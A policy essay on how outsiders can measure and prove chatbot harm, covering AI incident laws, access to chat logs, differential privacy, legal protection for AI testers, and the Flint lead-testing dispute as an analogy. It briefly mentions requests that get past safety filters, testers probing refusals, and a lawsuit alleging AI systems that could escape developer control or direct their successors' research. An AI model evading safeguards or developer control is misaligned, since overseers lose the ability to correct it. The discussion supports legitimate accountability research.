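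New laws on AI incidents also send information mainly to governments. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to report theirs to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The act requires authorities to protect confidential information in these reports and doesn't create a public register of incidents. Anyone in the EU can request documents from the Commission, which can withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests.

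California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't read them. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which will publish an annual summary from 2027 that combines incidents without identifying companies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and also provides for annual public reports.

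These laws will probably miss most of the harm that chatbots do to individuals. SB 53, for example, is mainly about disasters, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. Another California law, SB 243, is more useful for tracking such harm to individuals. As passed in 2025, it requires companion chatbot companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services, and it requires the state to publish the data. A high number could mean that many users are in crisis or that the chatbot refers people too readily, so readers will need a denominator and a description of what triggers a referral to interpret the figures.

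By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up model evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could give those evaluators the access they need, but independent monitors would gain only what the government chose or was required to publish.

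### Court orders and users' own data

A lawsuit has forced OpenAI to hand over more conversations than any researcher has obtained. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give their lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that at least 99.99% of them were irrelevant and offered to search for the relevant ones itself, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that removing identities, limiting the sample and restricting who could see it gave users enough protection.

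A sample that size would be very useful for measuring harm. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations. That would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if they came from different people and reviewers could identify them reliably. But the order gives outside researchers no access, and the lawyers and their experts can use the logs only for the lawsuit. The order does show that a company can draw a large sample of its logs and remove names without handing over everything.

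Families who sue over a death can also demand internal records, including warnings from the company's safety software. These records can show what the company knew about one user, but not how common such harm is across users. If the case settles, the public may never see them.

Users have a simpler route, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask any company for a copy of their personal data. The company normally has a month to respond. ChatGPT users can also export their chats from the settings menu and donate them to researchers. The GDPR right may cover more than the export does. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a safety flag on a user's conversation is probably the user's personal data too.

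If a few hundred users requested their flags and donated them with their chats, researchers could compare the company's labels with clinicians' judgements. They could then estimate how many cases the classifier had missed among those users, even if the company published nothing. The company might refuse to release the flags, arguing that they would reveal how its safety software works. The GDPR also doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so families may have no right to the conversations of a relative who died by suicide unless national law provides one.

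### The case against access

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access to their logs. People confide in chatbots because they believe nobody else is listening. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had hidden from her therapist. If users learn that academics may read their chats, some may stop asking for help at all, so research meant to protect people in crisis could make them more isolated.

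Removing names from chat logs isn't enough to prevent people from being identified. A conversation about a rare illness, a small town and a custody dispute can identify someone who never gave a name. It may also describe a spouse or a patient who has never used the chatbot and had no chance to object. Each new copy of the logs is another target for hackers. Researchers with good credentials may also misuse the data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed the data to a political consultancy.

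Companies also have secrets worth protecting. A competitor could train its own model on millions of ChatGPT's replies and use records of failed experiments to avoid repeating them. Attackers could learn from the logs which requests get past a safety filter. Even a well-meaning researcher might publish an example that thousands of others could copy to get past it.

Outsiders might misread the data. A novelist who asks for help with a suicide scene may look like a person in danger, and a classifier update may look like a sudden rise in harm. Bad headlines from such mistakes would give developers a reason to record less. Access also costs money, though most estimates cover the DSA as a whole rather than data access alone. Verfassungsblog cites compliance figures ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform.

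### How well safeguards answer it

Article 40 lets a regulator insist on a secure research environment, where researchers analyse data on a protected computer but can't take copies away. They might run a classifier on a million conversations and leave with a few totals, after someone has checked that the totals don't identify anyone. This arrangement reduces much of the worry about competitors and hackers, and would also have made it much harder to pass data to a political consultancy.

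Even in a secure environment, clinicians would have to read some conversations to check the classifier, perhaps thousands for a rare harm, and some users will object to any stranger reading their words. If the company runs the environment, it controls what data goes in and may be able to see what researchers search for. The DSA allows a third party to run it instead, which would usually be better when a harm figure is disputed.

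Totals can sometimes reveal an individual too. If a report counts three suicidal users in a village one week and two the next, neighbours may guess who left. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published total. It guarantees that, for any possible result:

probability with one person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. Someone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person was in the data.

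A standard method adds noise to a simple count of users, and the result is within about 3 ÷ ε of the true count 95% of the time. When ε is 0.1, that is plus or minus 30. An error of 30 would hardly matter if 1,500 users out of a million were affected, but it would make the figure useless for a small town with 10 cases.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because the noise tends to average out. By the simplest accounting, 52 weekly reports with an ε of 0.1 add up to an ε of 5.2 for someone who appears in all of them, and e^5.2 is about 180. Restoring the original protection over the whole year would require 52 times as much noise, or ±1,560 each week. That is larger than a count of 1,500 cases, but it would barely affect a count of 1.2 million, which is roughly what OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning implied in 2025. Differential privacy therefore suits national or global totals better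 than counts for small groups.

Adding this kind of noise doesn't correct flawed data, however. Facebook added it to the dataset on shared links that turned out to be missing half of the company's American users. The noise also doesn't protect people whose conversations clinicians read.

Strangers already read some people's chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier discussions and where the user may live. OpenAI uses software to remove personal information from the conversations, but acknowledges that it can miss some.

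According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it had told users about the contractors. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page.

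If contractors can read conversations to improve the product, it is hard to see why a few vetted clinicians, under stricter rules, couldn't read some to measure harm. This badly weakens the claim that conversations are too private for anyone outside the company to see. But users may not accept either practice, and someone upset to learn that contractors read conversations won't feel better on hearing that academics want to read them too.

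Telling users clearly would help with both. Constantin describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must tell people who will receive their data when it collects them, even if the recipients couldn't identify anyone. A developer could tell users that independent researchers may study a small random sample of chats, and give them a way to opt out. It could then publish its classifier's flag rate for people who opted out and for everyone else. If the rates were similar, excluding the people who opted out probably wouldn't bias the estimate much. Regulators could say what kind of notice is enough, but the EDPB, the body of Europe's privacy regulators, has no section on Article 40 in its 2026 guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together.

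Most of the other objections justify limiting access, not refusing it. Researchers studying how often a chatbot worsens a crisis don't need its source code, and they can describe a weakness in a safety filter without publishing the words that exploit it. The EU already expects companies to explain their data and supply records of changes, which would help researchers avoid misreading the data when, for example, a classifier has been updated. Developers could also have two weeks to point out errors before publication, provided they couldn't block the results.

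## When does the law let outsiders measure, sue and be believed?

Outsiders who can't get a developer's records have to gather their own evidence. The law determines whether they may collect it, whether they can sue the company, and how much weight a judge or regulator will give the evidence. People who monitor pollution in the United States have fairly strong rights in all three areas, although several states have recently restricted the use of community air data. People who monitor AI have weaker rights, partly because few laws set a limit that a chatbot can break.

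### Collecting data about pollution

Western Watersheds Project, a conservation group, tests streams on public land in Wyoming for faecal bacteria. Fifteen ranchers sued it, alleging that it had crossed private land to reach the water. The two sides settled, according to *Tenth Circuit Finds Wyoming Statutes Concerning Data Collection on Public Lands*, and the state then passed two laws, one criminal and one civil, against collecting such data.

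The 2015 versions prohibited people from entering "open land" without the owner's permission to collect data on air, water, soil, plants or animals for a government agency. A first offender faced up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, compared with six months and $750 for ordinary trespass. Agencies had to delete illegally collected data and could not consider it in their decisions.

Conservation groups sued, and Wyoming amended the laws in 2016. The new versions applied whether or not the data were for an agency. They also punished anyone who crossed private land without permission and then collected data on public land nearby. Taking a water sample, a photograph or handwritten notes counted as collecting data if the person also recorded the location.

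In *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), the Tenth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects recording facts about the environment because it is part of creating speech. Wyoming had argued that nobody has a right to trespass. The judges agreed, but thought the argument didn't address what the new laws added to the state's existing punishment for trespass, which was a penalty for what someone did afterwards on public land. They also noted that federal rules require state agencies to ask the public for data on water quality. The case went back to the district court, which ruled both laws unconstitutional in October 2018, according to ELR's *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2018).

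The ruling is of limited use to AI monitors. It doesn't give anyone a right to enter a factory or see its records, and the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Nobody has to accept terms of service to sample a public stream, but a chatbot's developer can set almost any terms it likes for using the chatbot.

### Testing a chatbot against its owner's rules

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed protections for outside AI testers in a post for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies often prohibited the research needed to find flaws. A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm, to see whether it refuses, looks just like a user who is breaking the rules, though a question about tariffs is unlikely to break any. OpenAI's terms also prohibit collecting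 ChatGPT's answers automatically, so a large scripted test of the app on any subject could break them.

The most likely penalty is a closed account, which deters a researcher who needs the account for other work much more than a criminal who can open another.

A lawsuit is less likely but could be much more expensive. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, punishes access to a computer "without authorization". In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act. The next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, holding that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not broken this law because he was allowed to use the database.

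A researcher who asks awkward questions through an ordinary account is therefore probably safe from the act. Borrowing someone else's password or getting around a technical block would be riskier, and leaving the work to an AI agent might be too. Techdirt's *9th circuit* page describes an August 2026 ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the act. It may be hard to tell which person, but anyone who sends an agent to run thousands of tests could be responsible for what it does.

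Companies can also sue for breach of contract. X, formerly Twitter, did so in 2023 after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, used automated tools to collect posts for its research. X blamed the group's reports for driving away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

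X appealed, and the judges seemed sceptical when they heard the case in autumn 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December.

A win for CCDH would help AI monitors, but it wouldn't make every breach of a company's terms safe. X struggled mainly because it wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the research. A company that sued over the cost of the data collection itself might do better. The data firm hiQ persuaded an appeal court that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't break the computer-misuse act, but it later lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment. Critics may also have to defend themselves abroad. *X Can Still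 Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking X's Irish defamation suit against Media Matters, another watchdog, because Media Matters had waited too long to object.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to people who test their products in good faith:

- a legal safe harbour, meaning that the company won't sue them;
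- a technical safe harbour, meaning that it won't close or restrict their accounts.

In return, testers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. Someone other than the company should help decide who is acting in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's security research policies at the time reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision for the companies.

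Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed people to stress-test its models but did not explicitly promise them legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways around particular safeguards, but those programmes mostly protect research that the company requested.

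The US government has been less helpful. Researchers asked for an exemption from the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from copyright law.

A safe harbour could also spoil the research it protects if testers have to register their accounts with the developer, which could then treat those accounts differently. A third party could hold the list of accounts instead, and tell the developer that an account belongs to a tester only if the developer closes it or threatens to sue.

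### Who can sue a polluter?

Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, members of the public can sue a polluter for breaking its permit. They must usually give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already pursuing the same violation diligently in court. A judge can order the polluter to stop and to pay penalties, which go to the US Treasury. The judge can also make it pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, which matters a lot to a small group.

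Plaintiffs suing under the Clean Water Act don't have to prove that the pollution made anyone ill, only that the company broke the rules. They can often use the company's own figures, because the Act requires permit holders to report what they discharge and makes the reports public. Self-monitoring has many weaknesses, but a company can't easily dismiss its own report as unreliable.

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) concerned a waste plant that had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proven harm to the river, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because the law requires injury to the plaintiff rather than to the river, and local people had stopped fishing and swimming there out of a reasonable fear of pollution. An organisation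 can sue on behalf of a member with such an injury.

### Who can sue an AI company?

No general US law lets the public enforce safety rules against AI developers. People who have been harmed can sue for damages, as several families have. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, also lets anyone injured by a violation of its rules on companion chatbots claim at least $1,000 per violation. A charity that has only measured the harm has not been injured, so it cannot make such a claim.

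Even the people in a monitor's data may not be able to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false mark in their files, but nobody outside the agency had seen it. By similar reasoning, a user who got dangerous advice from a chatbot and ignored it would probably have no federal claim for damages, though a monitor should still count the advice as a failure.

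The consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits took a broader approach on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want the judge to block more capable AI systems and to stop AI systems from directing research into their successors (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

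The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
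4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

California's courts don't have to apply the federal test for standing, but the state's Unfair Competition Law has its own. A private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy explains. Anyone could sue on the public's behalf until 2004, when voters added this requirement through Proposition 64.

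The groups' best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). The insurer Aetna had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they referred patients outside it. The association couldn't sue over its members' losses, but it had spent staff time responding to the policy. The court held that such spending can count as lost money. The organisation must be defending a genuine mission that it already had, and the costs must be separate from those of the lawsuit, according to the conditions quoted in At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023).

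Each of the four groups would therefore need to show what it spent because of these companies' practices. Work on AI hacking incidents might qualify. A group would find it harder to show that a disaster that hasn't happened has already cost it money, although it could point to what it has spent preparing for one. Lawyers were doubtful about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe even before this one, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Only one plaintiff needs standing for the case to go ahead, but the judge would then have to decide whether the five practices are illegal.

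The groups would probably have a harder time in federal court. In 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes, which is how an independent monitor spends most of its budget.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites incidents, including the breach of an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. This evidence shows that executives expected danger and that some systems have caused trouble, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

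A group with a narrower complaint might have a better chance. Suppose a crisis charity's helpline starts getting calls from people whose chatbot has reinforced their delusions, and staff spend 300 extra hours on those calls. If the charity records the hours and can connect the calls to one company's unlawful practice, it would have a loss much like the medical association's.

California's law lets public prosecutors, including the state attorney general, sue without having lost anything themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety in June 2026, and eight other states sued in October. A monitor with good data may therefore achieve more by giving it to a prosecutor than by suing alone.

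### When courts and regulators accept outside evidence

Residents of the Texas coast won one of the clearest court victories based on evidence collected by volunteers. Formosa Plastics' permit for its Point Comfort factory prohibited it from discharging more than trace amounts of floating solids. For years, Diane Wilson, a former shrimper, and other volunteers collected plastic pellets and powder from the water nearby. They brought 2,428 samples to court, along with photographs and videos. In *San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper v. Formosa Plastics* (2019), the judge ruled for them and called the company a "serial offender". Texas had earlier fined Formosa about $122,000. After the ruling, the company agreed to spend $50 million on local environmental projects and to stop discharging plastic.

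Unlike most air pollution, plastic pellets are visible to anyone, so the volunteers didn't need to calibrate an instrument. They also had samples from so many days that it was hard to blame one accidental spill. They would have found it much harder to prove a case about an invisible gas.

Outsiders can also challenge official measurements without offering their own. In *Craeynest* (2019), residents of Brussels and the legal charity ClientEarth argued that the authorities had put air monitors in the wrong places. The EU's Court of Justice held that national judges can check whether the locations meet the legal criteria and can order the authorities to correct them. It also held that pollution above the annual limit at a single monitor is enough to show a breach, even if the average across all the monitors is below the limit.

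The equivalent for AI would be a right to challenge how a developer chose the conversations behind a published figure. If the developer had left out very long chats, for example, a judge could order it to repeat the estimate with them included. AI laws don't clearly give outsiders such a right.

Outside evidence has a more modest role in the EPA's methane scheme, where it can force a company to investigate but doesn't prove that the company broke the law. Under rules completed in 2023, the agency can certify outside groups to report leaks of at least 100 kg an hour that they detect from aircraft or satellites. The EPA checks each report and passes it to the operator, which has five days to start investigating and 15 days to report back.

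This is a sensible way to use imperfect data, but in 2025 the EPA postponed the scheme until January 2027 while it reconsidered its wider methane rules. Official monitoring has suffered too. Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that would have expanded monitoring of hazardous air pollutants, two days before it was due to take effect.

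### The laws against community air data

Since 2024 Louisiana, Ohio and Kentucky have passed laws that stop regulators from using air data for enforcement unless it meets EPA-approved standards. *A Major Disappearance* (Alexander and Racino, 2026), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, found that chemical or manufacturing trade groups had backed all three laws.

Industry groups argue that community monitoring isn't reliable enough for enforcement, and their concerns are reasonable. Cheap sensors can read far too high before correction, and volunteers may put them in unsuitable places. Many of these sensors also can't identify which factory a pollutant came from. A company facing a large fine should be able to test the evidence against it, and false alarms would take up the time of regulators with few inspectors. Approved methods also give everyone the same rules, so a factory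 knows in advance what would count as a violation.

The argument would be stronger if official monitors could measure the pollution instead. Alexander and Racino examined 100 of the largest industrial sources of air pollution in the three states and West Virginia. For 71 of them, no government monitor in the state measures the chemical the facility releases most. The number of government air monitors nationwide has also fallen by nearly half in 20 years.

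This finding doesn't show that cheap sensors could fill the gap. Many of them measure only dust and smoke, and the chemical a factory releases most isn't always the most dangerous. Residents can sometimes use an approved laboratory method, but they may not be able to afford it. Still, a strict standard does more damage where nobody else is measuring, because the only alternatives to imperfect data are no data or the company's own.

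Industry's conduct in West Virginia also suggests that reliability was not its only concern. Lawmakers there offered a version of the bill that would have let regulators consider community data if it met manufacturers' requirements, but industry refused to support it. An official at the chemical company Chemours wrote in an internal email that the bill "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent".

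Federal law is more flexible. Since 1997 the EPA's rules have allowed "any credible evidence" of many air-pollution violations, not just results from the official test method. Companies can use such evidence in their defence too. The three state laws limit what state regulators can do, but they don't repeal that federal rule. Louisiana community groups challenged their state's law in federal court in 2025, arguing that it also violates their right to speak about what they measure. The Wyoming ruling should help them, although it came from a different appeal court and doesn't bind judges in Louisiana.

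### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the act's most strictly regulated class, models with "systemic risk".

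An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel doesn't have to prove that anyone has broken the law. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

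The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, however, and ordinary researchers can't send one. A university team with evidence that a chatbot was worsening mental health crises would have to persuade the panel to send it, and would probably have to argue that the harm was an EU-wide risk from the model rather than a fault in one company's app. That argument is reasonable, because the act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health. But alerts are better suited to reporting a dangerous flaw in a widely used model than separate cases of individual harm.

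Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the act. This is easier than persuading the panel to issue a qualified alert, but a complaint carries less authority.

### What standard should outside AI evidence meet?

If regulators accepted only approved methods for measuring AI harm, as the three states do for air, they would exclude nearly all outside evidence. For example, there is no approved classifier for chatbot-induced delusions. Accepting all outside evidence would be no better, since anyone can fake a screenshot or publish only a chatbot's worst answers.

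A better test is whether the likely error is large enough to change the conclusion. If an aircraft measures a methane leak at 300 kg an hour and the estimate could be wrong by half, the leak is still at least 150 kg an hour, well above the EPA's threshold of 100. That is better evidence than a reading of 101, give or take five, from a much more accurate instrument, because the second leak could be above or below the threshold.

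The same reasoning works for scripted tests of chatbots. Suppose a law allowed a chatbot to omit a crisis line from at most 5% of its replies to users who say they are suicidal. A team holds 300 conversations and finds 30 failures, or 10%. The 95% range is about 6.6% to 13.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the developer showed that three of the 30 were labelling mistakes, the rate would fall to 9%, with a range of 5.8% to 12.2%, and the conclusion would stand. With 18 failures, the range would be 3.3% to 8.7%, which includes 5%, so the team would need more conversations. The result would apply only to conversations like those tested, so the law would have to specify how to choose them.

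A standard that required a precise estimate of a rare harm's prevalence would rule out almost every outsider, because few could sample enough users.

The standard of proof should also depend on what the evidence is for. Asking a company to check its logs burdens it much less than fining it, so the request should require less proof.

| Purpose | What outsiders should provide | Closest existing model |
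|---|---|---|
| Make the developer check its records and reply | Dated transcripts and the exact prompts | EPA's methane reports |
| Open an official investigation | The same, plus every result, a second group's labels and the source of funding | Qualified alerts |
| Impose a penalty | A result that clears a legal limit even after allowing for error, and that the developer has had a chance to challenge | "Any credible evidence" in US air-pollution cases |

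Faked transcripts are a smaller problem than they seem, because the developer usually has the original. If researchers provide the account and the time of the conversation, the developer can compare the two versions. If it refuses to do so, or deleted the log after learning of the complaint, the regulator could presume that the transcript is genuine. To discourage careless reports, a regulator could certify monitors and revoke the certification of those who are repeatedly wrong.

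A standard of evidence won't help much unless the law defines what counts as a violation. Formosa's permit defined violations in terms that a volunteer with a net could check. SB 243 has one rule that is almost as simple. When a companion chatbot's operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, which a parent with a clock could test. But no law limits how many users a chatbot may drive into a crisis, so even a perfect estimate of that number would not by itself prove a violation.

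## What happens when official and independent figures disagree?

In 2015 the state of Michigan's figure for lead in Flint's tap water was below the federal limit, while the residents' figure was nearly double the limit. The laboratories on both sides probably measured their samples correctly, but the two sides had tested different homes in different ways, and the state had removed two high readings. Disagreements about smog in Beijing and sexualised images from the chatbot Grok also came largely from what each side counted.

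### The official tests in Flint

In April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and switched to the Flint River to save money. The river water was more corrosive, and the city added no chemicals to stop it from dissolving lead in old pipes. Langkjær-Bain describes in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* how a resident, LeeAnne Walters, noticed that her tap water was orange. A city employee found 104 parts per billion (ppb) of lead in one sample from her home and 397 ppb in another. State officials blamed her plumbing, although the pipes on her property were plastic.

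US federal rules require a city to test the homes most likely to have lead in their water. If more than 10% of the samples exceed 15 ppb, the city must warn residents and treat the water to reduce pipe corrosion, and it may have to replace lead pipes. Officials check this with the 90th percentile, the reading that 90% of samples don't exceed. To find it, they sort the readings from lowest to highest, multiply the number of samples by 0.9, and take the reading at that position, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

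Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. The American Statistical Association's *Activity Handout* lists the ten highest readings as 104, 42, 42, 29, 22, 21, 20, 18, 13 and 11. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality told the city to remove the 104 and the 20. The table shows the effect, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number.

| | Samples | Position of the 90th percentile | Reading there | Samples above 15 ppb |
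|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 71 | 63.9, so 64th | 18 ppb | 8 (11.3%) |
| Without the 104 | 70 | 63rd | 13 ppb | 7 (10%) |
| Without the 104 and the 20 | 69 | 62.1, so 62nd | 11 ppb | 6 (8.7%) |

The city reported 11 ppb. Other ways of calculating a percentile give slightly different results. Langkjær-Bain gives almost 19 ppb for the full set of samples and 12 ppb for the reduced set, while the American Statistical Association's *Excel Directions* gives 19.6 and 13. All of these methods put the full set above the limit and the reduced set below it.

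Calculations differ on what would have happened if the state had removed only one of Flint's lead samples. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* calculated 15.5 ppb, halfway between 13 and 18, which is still above the limit. The federal ranking method gives 13 ppb, because seven of the 70 remaining samples would have been above the limit, exactly 10%, and the rule requires more than 10%. Removing Walters's sample alone would therefore have brought Flint under the limit. One sample can move the percentile this far because no home had a reading between 13 and 18, as SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) points out.

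The state said it removed Walters's sample because her home had a water filter, and the sample that measured 20 because it came from a business when the rules require a home. In Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report*, the department's director denied that anyone had dropped the samples to change the result.

These reasons are weak even if the state described the rules correctly. The rules exclude homes with filters because a filter might make the water look cleaner than it is, so a filter can't explain the highest reading in the city. Walters also told the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, that she had disabled the filter before the test on the city's instructions. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician of the EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that some of the low readings may have come from unsuitable buildings too. An exclusion rule is fair only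 if officials apply it to every sample, preferably before they see the results.

### Which homes, and how they took the water

The choice of homes probably mattered more than the two missing samples. At least half of the samples should have come from homes with lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the water main. The city claimed that all of them did, but it produced no records of which homes had lead lines when the ACLU asked for them. Pieper, Martin and colleagues later checked the addresses against a database of the city's pipes and found lead lines at only seven of the 69 homes (*Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*).

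The ACLU also obtained an email that a state official sent five days before the deadline, when the city had 39 results and was over the limit. The official hoped the city would send in 61 more samples and "that they will be below" the limit. Seven of the homes the city then tested were on one stretch of road where it had replaced the water main in 2007, and none had more than 6 ppb. The city was also supposed to retest the 100 homes from its previous round, but it retested 13, all of which had tested low in that round. The ACLU was working with the residents on their own tests, so it wasn't neutral, but its account relies on the city's and state's documents.

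The city told residents to run the tap for at least five minutes, then leave it off for at least six hours before taking a sample. This may have lowered the readings further, because running the water first can wash away lead that has built up in the pipes, though how much is less clear. A study in Chicago found somewhat less lead after flushing, but chance could explain the difference. In New York's schools, nine times as many taps exceeded 15 ppb after the city stopped flushing them the night before a test. Researchers from Virginia Tech compared sampling with and without flushing at 20 Flint homes and found significantly lower results with the city's method.

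### The residents' tests

In August 2015 residents and the Virginia Tech team handed out 300 sampling kits. Each household left its tap off for at least six hours, without flushing it first, then filled a one-litre bottle. The household took two more samples after running the water for a while. The residents expected officials to accuse them of tampering, so they had each household seal and sign its kit, and the laboratory checked the seals.

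Pieper and colleagues report that 277 kits came back, of which 268 were valid samples of Flint's water. (Langkjær-Bain gives an earlier count of 271, with 45 samples above 15 ppb.) The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb, and 17% of the samples exceeded the limit.

The households were volunteers, and people with discoloured water may have been more willing to take part, which could make the result too high an estimate for the whole city. But the official test was supposed to concentrate on the riskiest homes, so it should have found more lead than a volunteer sample in which only 12% of homes had known lead lines.

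Pieper and colleagues used the volunteers' samples to estimate what a proper official test would have found. They combined all 32 homes that had lead lines with 32 others chosen at random, repeated this ten times, and got an average 90th percentile of 31.7 ppb. When they used only homes with copper lines, the average was 10.7 ppb, close to the city's official figure of 11. This is good evidence that the choice of homes explains most of the gap.

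The state at first denied the problem. A spokesman had already told residents to "relax" and called an EPA scientist who raised the alarm a "rogue employee". He now blamed lead plumbing in older homes rather than the city's water. The Virginia Tech team replied that it was also finding high lead in homes with modern plumbing.

Children's blood tests settled the dispute. Doctors at a local hospital compared results from the same months of 2013 and 2015. In Flint, the share of young children with high blood lead (at least 5 micrograms per decilitre) rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, it rose from 4% to 10.6%. Outside the city, where the water supply hadn't changed, the share did not rise significantly. The doctors announced early results at a press conference, and the city and county then issued health warnings. Flint went back to Detroit's water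 on 16 October.

The blood tests were persuasive partly because neither side in the water dispute had collected them. Later studies mostly support the doctors, but they make the size of the effect less certain:

- Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016), in *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, a study by federal health officials, found that the share of high results rose from 3.1% to 5% soon after the switch. After adjusting for age and season, the odds of a high result were 46% higher. The increase was smaller in 2015, and chance could explain it.
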